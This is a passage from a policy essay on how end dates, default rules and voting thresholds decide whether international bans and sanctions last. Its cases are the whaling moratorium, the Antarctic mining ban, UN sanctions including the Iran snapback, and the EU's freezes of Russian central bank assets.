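In 1972 a United Nations conference on the environment called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. According to the guest editorial *Whither Whaling?*, the International Whaling Commission, which then had 14 members, refused because it preferred to regulate each species and stock separately. Over the next ten years it cut catches and introduced a new management procedure, but the procedure ran into problems and the condition of the stocks remained unclear.

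By 1982 the membership had changed. Thirty-seven governments attended that year's meeting, including several, such as Belize, Costa Rica and Kenya, that had no whaling fleets. Twenty-five voted to set commercial catch limits at zero, seven voted against and five abstained. The convention required three-quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so the proposal needed 24 of 32. It would have failed if two of its supporters had voted against it.

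The new paragraph in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* provides for a review "based upon the best scientific advice", but it does not specify a stock size or scientific finding that would end the zero limit.

The words "and thereafter" mattered more than the promise of a review. They left the zero limit with no end date, so the ban's opponents needed three quarters of the votes to lift it. The Commission normally set catch limits for particular seasons. If it had done so with the zero limit, the ban's supporters would have needed three quarters of the votes to renew it when those seasons ended.

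### New dates, same zero

By 1990 the International Whaling Commission's scientists had assessed only a few of the stocks, and members left the catch limits at zero. Keeping them there soon became routine. The Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1998) notes that members had not changed the zero limits that year, so the catch tables needed only new dates.

Japan kept asking for a small quota of minke whales for its coastal towns. In its report for the following year, the International Whaling Commission (1999) records that "as in previous years" it did not adopt the proposal. Each year Japan had to propose the change and find the votes, while the ban's supporters only had to attend and vote no.

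### The catch formula of 1994

Meanwhile the scientists designed a new formula for setting quotas, the Revised Management Procedure. It uses past catches and estimates of how many whales are alive now, and sets lower quotas when the estimates are uncertain. If a stock seems to be below 54 per cent of its size before whaling, the quota is zero. The scientists tested the formula in computer simulations of a century of whaling, including cases where the data were badly wrong. The Commission accepted the formula in 1994.

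The Commission has never used the formula to set a commercial quota. Members had decided they also needed rules on inspectors, observers and catch reports. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that 16 of the 28 countries at that year's meeting voted to set up such a scheme and 11 abstained. Only Norway voted against it, because it wanted to end the ban immediately. Negotiations over the scheme continued until 2006 and then broke down.

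The whaling countries saw the demand for more rules as a delaying tactic. There was a good reason for inspections, since Russian scientists had revealed in the early 1990s that Soviet fleets had secretly killed more than 100,000 whales. But the whaling countries could also be right about the delay, because by then many governments opposed commercial whaling in any quantity and had no reason to complete a scheme that would let it resume. Their votes no longer depended on whether the stocks could support a hunt, which was the question in the 1982 text.

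In 2010 members of the International Whaling Commission considered a compromise that would have given Japan, Norway and Iceland limited quotas for ten years in return for bringing their whaling under the Commission's control. Even a state planning agency, the California Coastal Commission, objected, in *Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal* (2010). The talks failed. Without a deal the zero limit stayed in force, so the ban's supporters could reject the compromise and still keep the ban, even though the deal might have reduced the number of whales killed.

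### A majority that changed nothing

Opponents of the ban once won a vote, in June 2006 on St Kitts, when members declared by 33 votes to 32, with one abstention, that the ban was no longer necessary. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) explains that a resolution needs only a simple majority, but it cannot change the catch limits, so the ban remained.

Rachel Siewert, an Australian senator quoted in Scoop's *Diplomacy maintains the status quo on whaling*, called the result symbolic and said Japan needed 53 votes to overturn the ban. Her figure assumes that all 70 members would vote. Only 65 voted for or against the declaration, so 49 votes would have been enough, 16 more than Japan's side had.

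At a 2018 meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, Japan proposed creating a committee on sustainable whaling and cutting the majority needed to change the rules from three quarters to just over half, according to Gazeta's *Proposta que abria espaço pra liberação da caça de baleias é barrada*. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27, with two abstentions. Those 27 votes would not have been enough to end the ban that year even under the rule Japan wanted.

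The three-quarters rule has also blocked new protection. South American governments have been proposing a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since the late 1990s. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported a vote of 39 to 25 in 2018. In 2024 the vote was 40 to 14, according to Stanway's *South Atlantic whale sanctuary plan blocked at international meeting*. The proposal needed 41 of the 54 votes cast, so it failed by one. Because the rule requires three votes in favour for every vote against, a small group voting together can block a proposal that most members support.

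| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Zero commercial catch limits | 25 | 7 | 78% | adopted |
| 2006 | Declaration against the ban | 33 | 32 | 51% | adopted, no effect on the limits |
| 2018 | Japan's plan | 27 | 41 | 40% | failed |
| 2018 | South Atlantic sanctuary | 39 | 25 | 61% | failed, needed 75% |
| 2024 | South Atlantic sanctuary | 40 | 14 | 74% | failed, needed 75% |
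| 2024 | Resolution backing the ban | 37 | 12 | 76% | adopted |

These counts allow a rough test of what kept the ban going. If it had needed three quarters of the votes to continue, its supporters would have lost badly in 2006, with 32 of 65 votes, and in 2018, with 41 of 68. In 2024 they would have had exactly the 37 votes they needed. If the ban had continued by default but a simple majority could end it, it would have been in danger in 2006 and safe in 2018 and 2024.

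So under a simple-majority rule, the result would probably have been similar in most years whichever side had to find the votes. Under a three-quarters rule, the result depended almost entirely on which side needed them, as in the ten-party example where eight votes were needed. This test treats votes on declarations and packages as votes on the ban itself, which is a rough approximation. Governments may vote more freely when a vote has no practical effect, and both camps would have recruited more members if a bare majority had been enough.

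### How Norway, Iceland and Japan got out

Norway, which had objected to the zero limit, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. *Walfang in Europa* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026) reports that Norwegian whalers killed 418 minke whales this year from a quota of 1,641, and that they never come close to filling the quota. Only a few fishermen still hunt whales, so the limit on Norway's catch now comes from something other than the Commission, probably weak demand for the meat.

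Iceland did not object in time, so the ban bound it. It left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation stating that it did not accept the ban, as Bénin Web TV's *Islande : le gouvernement veut interdire définitivement la chasse commerciale à la baleine* (2026) recounts. Leaving and rejoining gave Iceland roughly the same exemption Norway had got by objecting 20 years earlier. Other members disputed whether this was allowed, but accepted the reservation by 19 votes to 18. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

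Japan took the longest to get out of the ban. It objected in 1982 but withdrew its objection a few years later, after the United States threatened Japan's access to American fishing grounds. It then relied on an article of the convention that lets a government issue permits to kill whales for research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research. Four years later, in Florianópolis, Japan needed 51 of 68 votes to end the ban and got 27.

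Protothema's *Japan to resume commercial whaling next year after pulling out of IWC* (2018) reported that Japan announced its withdrawal on 26 December 2018, six days before the deadline to give notice for leaving in mid-2019. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that Japan would hunt only in its own territorial and economic waters and would stop whaling in the Antarctic. Once outside the convention, Japan could no longer use the article on research whaling to justify hunting there.

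Australia called the withdrawal regrettable but welcomed the end of Japanese whaling in the Southern Ocean. However, Japan has since hunted more in its own waters, and in 2024 the EU proposed the resolution backing the ban partly because of what it called a "recent and significant expansion" of Japan's commercial whaling. Japan no longer had a vote, but the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* reports that Norway voted against the resolution and Iceland abstained.

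Norway, Iceland and Japan together caught 825 whales in 2023, compared with tens of thousands a year worldwide in the early 1960s. The ban has failed to stop the three governments that most wanted to hunt, but it has probably kept others from starting again. It also seems to have lasted partly because those three could object, make reservations or leave. Otherwise, they would have had much more reason to wreck the Commission or set up a rival to it. Norway and Iceland helped found a North Atlantic body in 1992, but it has never replaced the Commission.

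Each of these easy exits makes the ban safer inside the Commission, because an opponent stops voting or stops caring, but the ban then covers less of the whaling that takes place.

### Hobart, 2026

The Commission last met in Hobart, Tasmania, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales, with Palau, St. Kitts and Nevis, St. Lucia and Togo as co-sponsors. Alberts (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that the resolution set out a way to resume commercial whaling but was withdrawn on the last day.

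Antigua had withdrawn similar resolutions in 2022 and 2024, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Petition calls on Antigua and Barbuda to support a ban* (2026). Even if this one had passed, it would have had no more legal effect on the ban than the 2006 declaration. Its sponsors may have hoped to show that support for the ban was falling, though a heavy defeat would have shown the opposite.

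Antigua has never hunted whales commercially, and in 1982 it voted for the ban. OceanCare's *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda* reports that in 2024 Antigua's commissioner, Daven Joseph, was asked about a possible deal with Japan. He pointed to more than $200 million in Japanese support over two decades and replied, "Is that wrong?" OceanCare campaigns against whaling, and the aid doesn't prove that Japan bought Antigua's vote. But campaigners say Japan still has allies in the Commission who argue for its position, so it may have lost less influence by leaving than the loss of one vote suggests.

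The proposed South Atlantic sanctuary failed again, this time by four votes, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. Greenpeace complained that supporters such as Finland and Luxembourg had not attended. Their two votes alone would not have closed the gap. Alberts says that all 89 member governments attended, while Rhein-Zeitung says just over 60 did. The lower figure fits better with Greenpeace's complaint.

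Poor attendance is less of a threat to the ban than to the sanctuary proposal, because the ban's supporters need just over a quarter of the votes cast to keep it. About two dozen EU governments belong to the International Whaling Commission. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be adopted* (2026) would give them a common position for the meetings of 2026, 2028 and 2030. If they all attended and voted together, they could keep the ban in force on their own.

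Opponents of whaling may soon gain more from Iceland's parliament than from the Commission. Iceland's government, which has a majority, plans to introduce a bill in February 2027 to ban whaling permanently, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). A ban would leave Norway and Japan as the only countries hunting whales commercially. If the bill passes, Iceland will have stopped because of domestic politics, 20 years after its reservation allowed it to resume.

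The whaling ban began as a pause for an assessment due by 1990, and 36 years later it is permanent in practice.

### The mining ban does not expire in 2048

The Antarctic mining ban has never had an end date. It comes from the 1991 *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, known as the Madrid Protocol, which supplements the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Article 7 prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research".

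Without an amendment, the Antarctic mining ban "will remain in force indefinitely", according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol*. Many people nonetheless think that it runs out in 2048. Tracey's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* says that the ban's status is often misunderstood. The Week's *Valuable minerals under Antarctica's melting ice could mean a drilling-ban reversal* describes 2048 as the year from which governments can ask for changes to the Antarctic Treaty, but they can propose changes to the treaty or the protocol at any time.

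Under Article 25 of the protocol, any consultative party can ask for a conference to review how the protocol is working from 14 January 2048, fifty years after it took effect. The consultative parties are the governments that do substantial research in Antarctica and so can vote on how it is run. There are now 29, alongside 29 non-voting parties, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (2026). There will be no conference unless a consultative party asks for one, and the ban continues either way.

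A review conference would, however, have different voting rules. Until 2048 every consultative party must agree to any change, according to the explanatory notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013). The majorities that would apply at a review conference, reproduced in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty*, give special weight to the 26 governments that were consultative parties when they adopted the protocol in 1991.

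| Step | Now | At a review conference after January 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a change | all 29 consultative parties | a majority of all parties, including 20 of the original 26 |
| Bring it into force | all 29 ratify | 22 of 29 ratify, including all of the original 26 |

The figure of 22, three quarters of the 29 consultative parties rounded up, makes no practical difference because all 26 original governments must ratify. The new rules therefore remove the veto of only three governments, Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic, which became consultative parties after 1991. Any one of the original 26, which include Australia, China, Russia and the United States, could still keep the ban in force.

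Article 25 adds a condition that applies only to mining. The ban continues unless a binding legal regime on mining is in force, with an agreed way to decide whether mining is acceptable and on what terms. Any amendment to Article 7 that a review conference proposes must include such a regime. Governments therefore could not delete the ban and leave mining unregulated. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty says introducing such a regime would require consensus.

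### The failed convention of 1988

The condition resembles an agreement that the same governments had just abandoned. They had finished the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* in Wellington in June 1988, after six years of negotiation. It would have permitted mining under strict controls, but it could take effect only if all seven governments with territorial claims in Antarctica joined. In 1989 two of them, Australia and France, decided not to.

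The mining convention could not take effect without Australia and France, which pushed for a full ban instead. In 1991 negotiators drafted a ban that could end only if every consultative party agreed. The United States rejected that draft because any one government could have kept the ban in force forever. It had reason to worry, since Australia and France had just blocked a mining agreement that the others had spent six years negotiating. The final text was a compromise.

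Under that compromise, if an amendment adopted by a review conference has not entered into force within three years, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. The 1959 treaty already had a similar clause, with a wait of two years instead of three, so the negotiators had a model. The United States probably wanted to use it because the 1988 convention had failed.

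El Espectador's *El último territorio sin dueño* argues that this clause deserves more concern than the supposed expiry date. That seems right, because governments are slow to ratify even when they aren't deliberately obstructing. The protocol itself took more than six years to enter into force after they signed it. In 2005 the consultative parties agreed on an annex about liability for environmental accidents. By 2025 nine of them, including the United States, China and Japan, had not approved it, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025).

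An amendment on mining would probably also miss a three-year deadline, even if most governments supported it, and any party could then leave. One government can therefore stop the others from lifting the ban for everyone by refusing to ratify the amendment, but its refusal would help to give every party the right to leave. Adoption needs the votes of 20 of the original 26, so at least seven of them would have to vote against the amendment at the conference to keep parties from gaining that right.

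At least seven parties seem likely to oppose ending the ban. In 2016 the parties declared their "strong and unequivocal commitment" to it, though such a declaration is easy for a government to make 32 years before 2048. Even if a conference met and adopted an amendment in 2048, no party could leave under this clause until 2053.

### Wanting to leave

The whaling convention lets members leave in any year. The Madrid Protocol has no ordinary withdrawal clause, so a government that wanted to mine would have no obvious legal way out before a review conference. So far the protocol has not been under more strain than the whaling ban, though it should be if being unable to lift a ban pushes strong opponents to leave. The most likely reason is that mining in Antarctica would be extremely expensive and no government has needed to mine there.

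That could change slowly. El Español's *La Antártida rompe las reglas geopolíticas* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Climate Change* that estimates Antarctica's ice-free area could grow by about 550 per cent over the next three centuries. The Week says 30 years, which looks like a mistake, since it also quotes the study's prediction that mining will become more viable "over the coming centuries". Most of the newly exposed land would therefore appear long after 2048.

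Offshore oil and gas may tempt governments sooner. Daily Maverick reports that Russia claims to have done most of the marine surveys of East Antarctica's potential reserves, which may total 70 billion tons. The mining ban exempts scientific research, so whether these surveys break it depends on their purpose, as it did with Japan's research whaling. A government that dislikes a ban and cannot easily leave it has a strong incentive to stretch its exemptions. Surveys do much less harm than drilling, but a government can also use them to judge whether leaving would be worthwhile.

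### Who decides that a condition is met

Governments often make a ban easier to accept by linking it to a condition, such as a scientific assessment or a system of regulation. The whaling ban came with a promise of an assessment, and scientists eventually produced assessments and a formula for safe quotas. Their work did not affect the ban, because only the Commission could decide that it was sufficient, and acting on it required three quarters of the votes. The rules therefore allowed a minority that opposed whaling on principle to ignore the science.

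The Antarctic condition is clearer, since lawyers can check whether a binding regime is in force. But creating one requires the agreement of the governments that could already block an end to the ban. The condition therefore doesn't help anyone who wants to mine, and mainly protects against a careless repeal.

To make a condition effective, drafters would have to name someone who can declare it met and let that declaration end the ban without another vote. The whaling Commission could have given its scientists this power in 1982, for example by letting their formula replace the zero limit once they had finished testing it. Whaling would probably have resumed in the 1990s, at least for minke whales. But far fewer than 25 governments might have voted for the ban on those terms, and both camps would have had strong reasons to lobby over who sat on the scientific committee. Calls to prohibit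 superintelligence until certain conditions are met raise the same issue of who can declare them met and whether that declaration ends the ban.

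## Sanctions on Iraq, Iran and Russia: what happened when the default was switched

The whaling ban has lasted and the WTO's duty ban has not, but the two differ in many ways besides their end clauses. Sanctions allow a closer comparison because the UN Security Council and the European Union have each imposed similar sanctions with opposite defaults. These sanctions are decisions rather than treaties, so members can change the end clause without ratifying anything.

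Security Council decisions on sanctions need votes from nine of its 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them. These rules applied to all the UN sanctions described here, whether they continued or expired by default.

### Iraq and the reverse veto

On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq and set no end date. In April 1991, after the war, Resolution 687 provided that the ban on buying Iraq's oil and other exports would end once the Council agreed, among other things, that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. The Council would also review, every 60 days, the ban on selling goods to Iraq. If a review produced no decision, the sanctions stayed in place.

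In 1993 David Caron, an American international lawyer, pointed out that a permanent member can use its veto to stop the Council from ending a measure that has no end date. He called this the *reverse veto*, in contrast to the more familiar use of the veto to stop the Council from acting. The United States needed eight other votes, and no veto from the other four permanent members, to impose the sanctions on Iraq, but it could keep them in force alone.

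Caron was mainly concerned with the Council's legitimacy. Governments could vote for sanctions for one purpose, and a permanent member could then use them for another. President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want the sanctions lifted while Saddam Hussein was in power, although Resolution 687 did not require Iraq to change its leader. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, President Clinton's secretary of state, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons, which left Iraq with less reason to comply.

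Caron suggested that the Council could deal with this when it first imposed a measure. It could set an end date, so that the measure would lapse unless the Council renewed it, or it could change the vote needed to end the measure, for example by letting any nine members end the sanctions, with no veto.

By the later 1990s, France, Russia and China wanted to ease the Security Council's embargo on Iraq, which was causing severe hardship, but the United States and Britain did not. The two sides could agree only on exceptions, such as letting Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine. In December 1999 the Council offered to suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with new inspectors. The sanctions would have resumed automatically unless the Council renewed the suspension. Iraq refused to admit the inspectors until late 2002, and the Council never used the arrangement.

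The embargo ended on 22 May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed Iraq's government. By then the United States and Russia had switched positions. The United States wanted the sanctions lifted so that Iraq could sell its oil freely, while Russia at first insisted that inspectors certify Iraq's disarmament, as the old resolutions required. Russia could have used the reverse veto to keep the sanctions in place, but it gave way within weeks.

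### End dates and the veto

From 2000 the Council put end dates on many new sanctions. That May it imposed a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war. The two countries signed a peace agreement in December, and the Council let the embargo lapse the following May. Sales of rough diamonds had financed rebels in Sierra Leone, and in July 2000 the Council banned buying them from the country for 18 months. It renewed the ban twice, then let it lapse in June 2003. In both cases the fighting had ended and few members still wanted the sanctions. Because the sanctions had expiry dates, the Council did not have to negotiate an end to them.

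The Council's sanctions on Mali, by contrast, expired after a year unless it voted to renew them. It introduced them in 2017 against people who obstructed the country's peace agreement. In August 2023 Mali's military government asked the Council to end them. Thirteen members voted for another year and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal, and the sanctions lapsed the next day.

The voting threshold was the same for Iraq and Mali. The sanctions on Iraq had no end date, so one permanent member could keep them in place when most of the Council wanted to ease them. The sanctions on Mali had an end date, which let one permanent member end them even though 13 of the 15 members wanted to keep them. Setting an end date therefore moved the decisive veto from governments that liked the sanctions to those that disliked them, but it did not reduce the power of a single permanent member. To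 do that, the Council would have needed Caron's other remedy, a different voting rule.

The sanctions on North Korea's weapons programmes contain both defaults. The sanctions, which began in 2006, have no end date, but the panel of experts that served as their main independent monitor needed a new mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia, which had begun using North Korean missiles in Ukraine, vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel shut down at the end of April. The sanctions remain in force because Russia could not lift them without nine votes and the agreement of the United States, Britain and France.

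### How the Iran snapback works

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran broke the agreement. Under the ordinary rules, they would have needed a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

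Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement in July 2015, avoided this by changing what the Council would vote on. Any participant could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another (UN News, 2025). The Council then had 30 days to vote on a draft resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If it did not adopt one, the old sanctions returned automatically, which diplomats call the "snapback".

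A notification changed the default but not the voting threshold. Until then, sanctions relief continued by default, and Russia or China could veto new sanctions. Once a participant had given notice, sanctions would return unless a resolution preserved the relief, and France, Britain or the United States could veto that resolution. Any participant could switch the default, and a permanent member could also veto an attempt to switch it back. Germany could start the process but, without a veto, couldn't block a reversal by itself.

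The snapback power was also due to expire with the rest of Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, ten years after the agreement's formal adoption.

The United States was the first government to try to use the mechanism. In August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear agreement, it notified the Security Council that it was restoring UN sanctions. Thirteen of the other 14 members objected that it was no longer a participant, and the Council never voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Nearly every other government considered them still lifted.

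### August and September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) gave their own notification on 28 August 2025. France told the Council that Iran had stopped implementing its commitments in 2019 and had since exceeded all the agreement's limits. The E3 had offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo covering all Iran's nuclear facilities, including those Israel and the United States had attacked in June. Russia thought this showed serious progress, but France disagreed, saying it still had no clear account of where 450 kilograms of enriched uranium was.

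On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue the relief. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026, to leave time for talks. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records that this proposal also failed, by four votes to nine with two abstentions. The United States said the sanctions would return on the evening of 27 September.

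Suppose instead that the E3 had needed a resolution to impose sanctions. If all nine members that voted against relief had supported it, it would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China would have vetoed it. Some of the nine might not have voted for sanctions, in which case the resolution would have failed without a veto. Either way, the same opinions on the Council would have left Iran free of UN sanctions.

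The resolution to keep the sanctions relief needed nine votes and got four, so it would have failed even if the Western members had no veto. But the elected members knew it could not pass, and some may have voted differently if their votes could have saved it.

The October deadline probably affected the timing. The E3 had to begin by mid-September for the 30 days to run out before their power expired. They also had reason to act before October, when Russia would chair the Council. A government with the power to restore a limit may use that power before it expires, even if it would rather continue negotiating. A longer deadline would have removed that pressure. Both sides had suggested one, but the E3 wanted concessions first, while Russia and China offered an extension without them.

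### Sanctions that Russia and China do not recognise

Before the first vote, Russia told the Council there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" to use the snapback, and called the E3 "chronic violators" of the agreement. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal from the agreement in 2018 and said Council members disagreed about whether the E3 had invoked the mechanism properly. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant.

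Britain had the stronger argument on the text, because Resolution 2231 does not require the Council to judge whether a complaint is justified. Russia and China had a more reasonable point about fairness. Iran lost the economic benefits promised in the agreement when the United States left, and the snapback then penalised Iran for scaling back its own commitments.

After the vote of 26 September, Russia's delegate said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." He said Resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October. Iran's foreign minister called any attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void". On 18 October Iran, Russia and China wrote to the United Nations to say that the resolution had ended.

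Governments now disagree about which default took effect. In the Western view, the old sanctions are back with no end date, so Iran is in much the same position as Iraq in the 1990s, and one permanent member can keep them in force. In the Russian and Chinese view, no UN sanctions remain. An automatic clause can restore sanctions in law without any government's consent at the time, but governments still have to enforce them. The Council has not adopted a resolution saying that the sanctions are back, which makes it easier for Russia and China to deny that they are.

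### Six-month renewals and their price

In 2022 the EU froze about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. According to Euronews (2025), €185 billion of this was at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments, and private banks held the rest. All 27 EU governments had to agree every six months to keep the money frozen. Any one of them could end the freeze by refusing, without notifying anyone, and EU sanctions have no snapback to restore it.

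Hungary, under its then prime minister, Viktor Orbán, used the expiry dates to seek concessions from other governments, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site Newsbomb (2026). Newsbomb adds that the six-month term for sanctions on individuals was a compromise to meet Hungarian objections. The Ukrainian magazine Focus (2026), drawing on the same report, says Hungary asked for people loyal to the Kremlin to be taken off the sanctions list, or for money from Brussels.

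In January 2025 Hungary dropped its objection to renewing the economic sanctions on Russia a few days before they were due to expire, after the European Commission issued a statement on protecting energy supplies. In March it agreed to renew the individual sanctions after the other governments took four people off the list, including a sister of the metals billionaire Alisher Usmanov.

But Hungary never let the freeze lapse. A government that wants concessions in return for its agreement must eventually agree. The danger was that a government might one day want the money released more than any concession the others could offer, or might misjudge how much they would concede.

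### December 2025: no renewal date and no single veto

On 12 December 2025 the EU adopted a second freeze with different rules. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* prohibits any transfer of the assets of Russia's central bank and has no expiry date. Governments based it on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority, without the European Parliament's approval. A qualified majority means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against.

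The timing had two main causes. An American peace plan would have put part of the money into US-led investments, and EU governments feared losing control of it. They were also discussing how to use the assets to support a loan to Ukraine, and a lender cannot rely much on security that one government could release within six months.

Under Article 6 of the regulation, the freeze ends when Russia stops its war, pays reparations that allow Ukraine to rebuild without economic harm to the EU, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. A ceasefire alone would not be enough. The Commission must review the regulation every year, first by 31 December 2026. Kreilinger (2025) explains in *Article 122 TFEU* that the Commission must propose an amendment to end the freeze, and the Council must pass it by qualified majority. As with the whaling ban, a review that leads to no decision leaves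 the measure in force. Unlike the whaling ban, Article 6 provides that the measures "shall cease to apply" once the conditions are met, so Russia could at least ask a court to find that they had been.

The table compares this freeze with the EU's other sanctions on Russia as they stood in mid-2026.

| EU measure | If nobody acts | What it takes to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on individuals and companies | end after six months | all 27 governments renew |
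| Economic sanctions, including the original asset freeze | end after 12 months (six until June 2026) | all 27 governments renew |
| Asset freeze of December 2025 | continues | a Commission proposal and a qualified majority to end it |

The December decision changed both the default and the threshold. Allowing renewal by qualified majority, even with the six-month expiry kept, would have been enough to take away Hungary and Slovakia's power to end the freeze. Removing the expiry date protects the freeze against a larger loss of support, because any four governments with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population between them can now stop the Council from releasing the money. Germany, France and Poland together have over 40 per cent, so they would need only one more country.

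If the governments had removed the expiry date but kept unanimity, any one of them could have blocked the money's release indefinitely, even after the other 26 had accepted a peace settlement. This would have been another reverse veto, held by 27 governments instead of five. Deciding by qualified majority avoids this, though the Commission can still prevent a vote by not making a proposal.

It is too early to credit the new rules with keeping the money frozen, because it stayed frozen under the old rules too. No government has yet come close to ending the freeze under either set of rules. But the other governments no longer have to offer Hungary or Slovakia concessions in return for their consent to keep these assets out of Russia's hands.

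Renewing the old freeze required unanimity, but the treaty seemed to allow a qualified majority to replace it with one that never needed renewal. If the replacement had also required unanimity, Hungary could have blocked it or demanded concessions in return for its agreement.

### Objections to the second route

Orbán called the decision "unlawful". Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta voted for it, but Kreilinger reports that they added a statement saying it should not set a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy.

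*From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp, makes the fullest legal case against basing the new freeze on Article 122. EU law separates foreign policy, where sanctions normally need unanimity, from economic policy, and Article 40 of the Treaty on European Union protects the foreign policy procedures from being bypassed. A measure's main purpose determines which policy it falls under. Leichsenring and Popp doubt that the freeze's main purpose had become economic, because its wording is almost identical to that of the freeze in the EU's existing sanctions. In a later comment, Leichsenring adds that five other regulations the EU based on Article 122 in response to the war all had time limits.

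Another commenter, Bruno Immanuel Striebel, replies that the EU's court has not yet interpreted Article 40 in its present form, and has previously allowed laws with foreign policy aims on other legal bases. The regulation also gives real economic grounds, including the cost of Russian sabotage and of supporting Ukraine for longer if Russia could spend the money on the war. The objection is still hard to dismiss, because governments already had a freeze that did the same job and mainly gained freedom from having to renew it unanimously.

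Russia's central bank is now challenging the regulation freezing its assets in the EU Court, as case T‑150/26 (Global Sanctions, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026). The bank argues that the Council needed unanimity and that the freeze violates its property rights, its access to justice and the immunity of states and their central banks, according to TASS's *Bank of Russia challenges regulation that blocks transfer of assets* (2026). Leichsenring and Popp think Russia is very unlikely to win, and that a challenge by an outvoted EU government would be more dangerous.

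In May 2026 a Moscow court awarded the central bank nearly €200 billion against Euroclear, but the regulation bars EU courts from enforcing such an award. Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026) reports that in September the bank brought a second action in the EU court over rules that stop it from collecting the money. On 6 October the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported that the court had allowed 12 EU governments, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to take part in a case about the ban on moving the reserves.

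If the court annulled the regulation, the new freeze would end without any vote by governments. The older freeze would still keep the money frozen until its next expiry date, so the EU has good reason to keep renewing it.

### The renewals that remain

In June 2026, after Orbán had left office, EU governments agreed to renew the economic sanctions for 12 months instead of six. The EU diplomatic service's announcement, *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (EEAS, 2026), gives the new end date as 31 July 2027. The sanctions still end unless all 27 governments renew them, but a government that wants concessions now has one opportunity a year to demand them instead of two.

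The governments then tried to give the sanctions on individuals and companies a 12-month term too. These sanctions covered about 2,600 names when the EU renewed them in March, according to Ukrinform's *EU extends sanctions against Russia for another six months* (2026), and were due to expire on 15 September. Slovakia blocked the 12-month term on 2 September and again on 9 September. It wanted six months and the removal of several people from the list, according to Censor.NET's *European Union fails to extend sanctions against Russia for one year* (2026).

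Slovakia had accepted 12 months for the economic sanctions in June. It may have resisted here because a list of names is easier to bargain over: the other governments can remove one or two people and keep the rest. A shorter term would let Slovakia ask again in March. According to Euronews' *French-Slovak veto deepens EU deadlock on Russia sanctions renewal* (2026), France was also blocking agreement by 14 September, in a dispute involving Usmanov. The central bank's €210 billion was no longer at stake in that argument.

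## Evidence on whether defaults sway governments

Slovakia knew when the EU's sanctions on individuals would expire and used the date to bargain. But part of the case for automatic renewal depends on governments being less alert. The ten-party example assumed that half of the governments that disliked a limit would let the deadline pass without objecting. Individuals often behave this way in experiments, but the evidence about governments is thinner and harder to interpret.

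### Students and savers

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students in Boston and at Harvard, most of them first-year MBA students. One question asked how they would invest an inheritance. Some students were told they had inherited cash and chose among several investments. Others were told they had inherited a portfolio that already contained one of those investments, which they could keep or switch at almost no cost. The students were not paid, and their choices had no real consequences.

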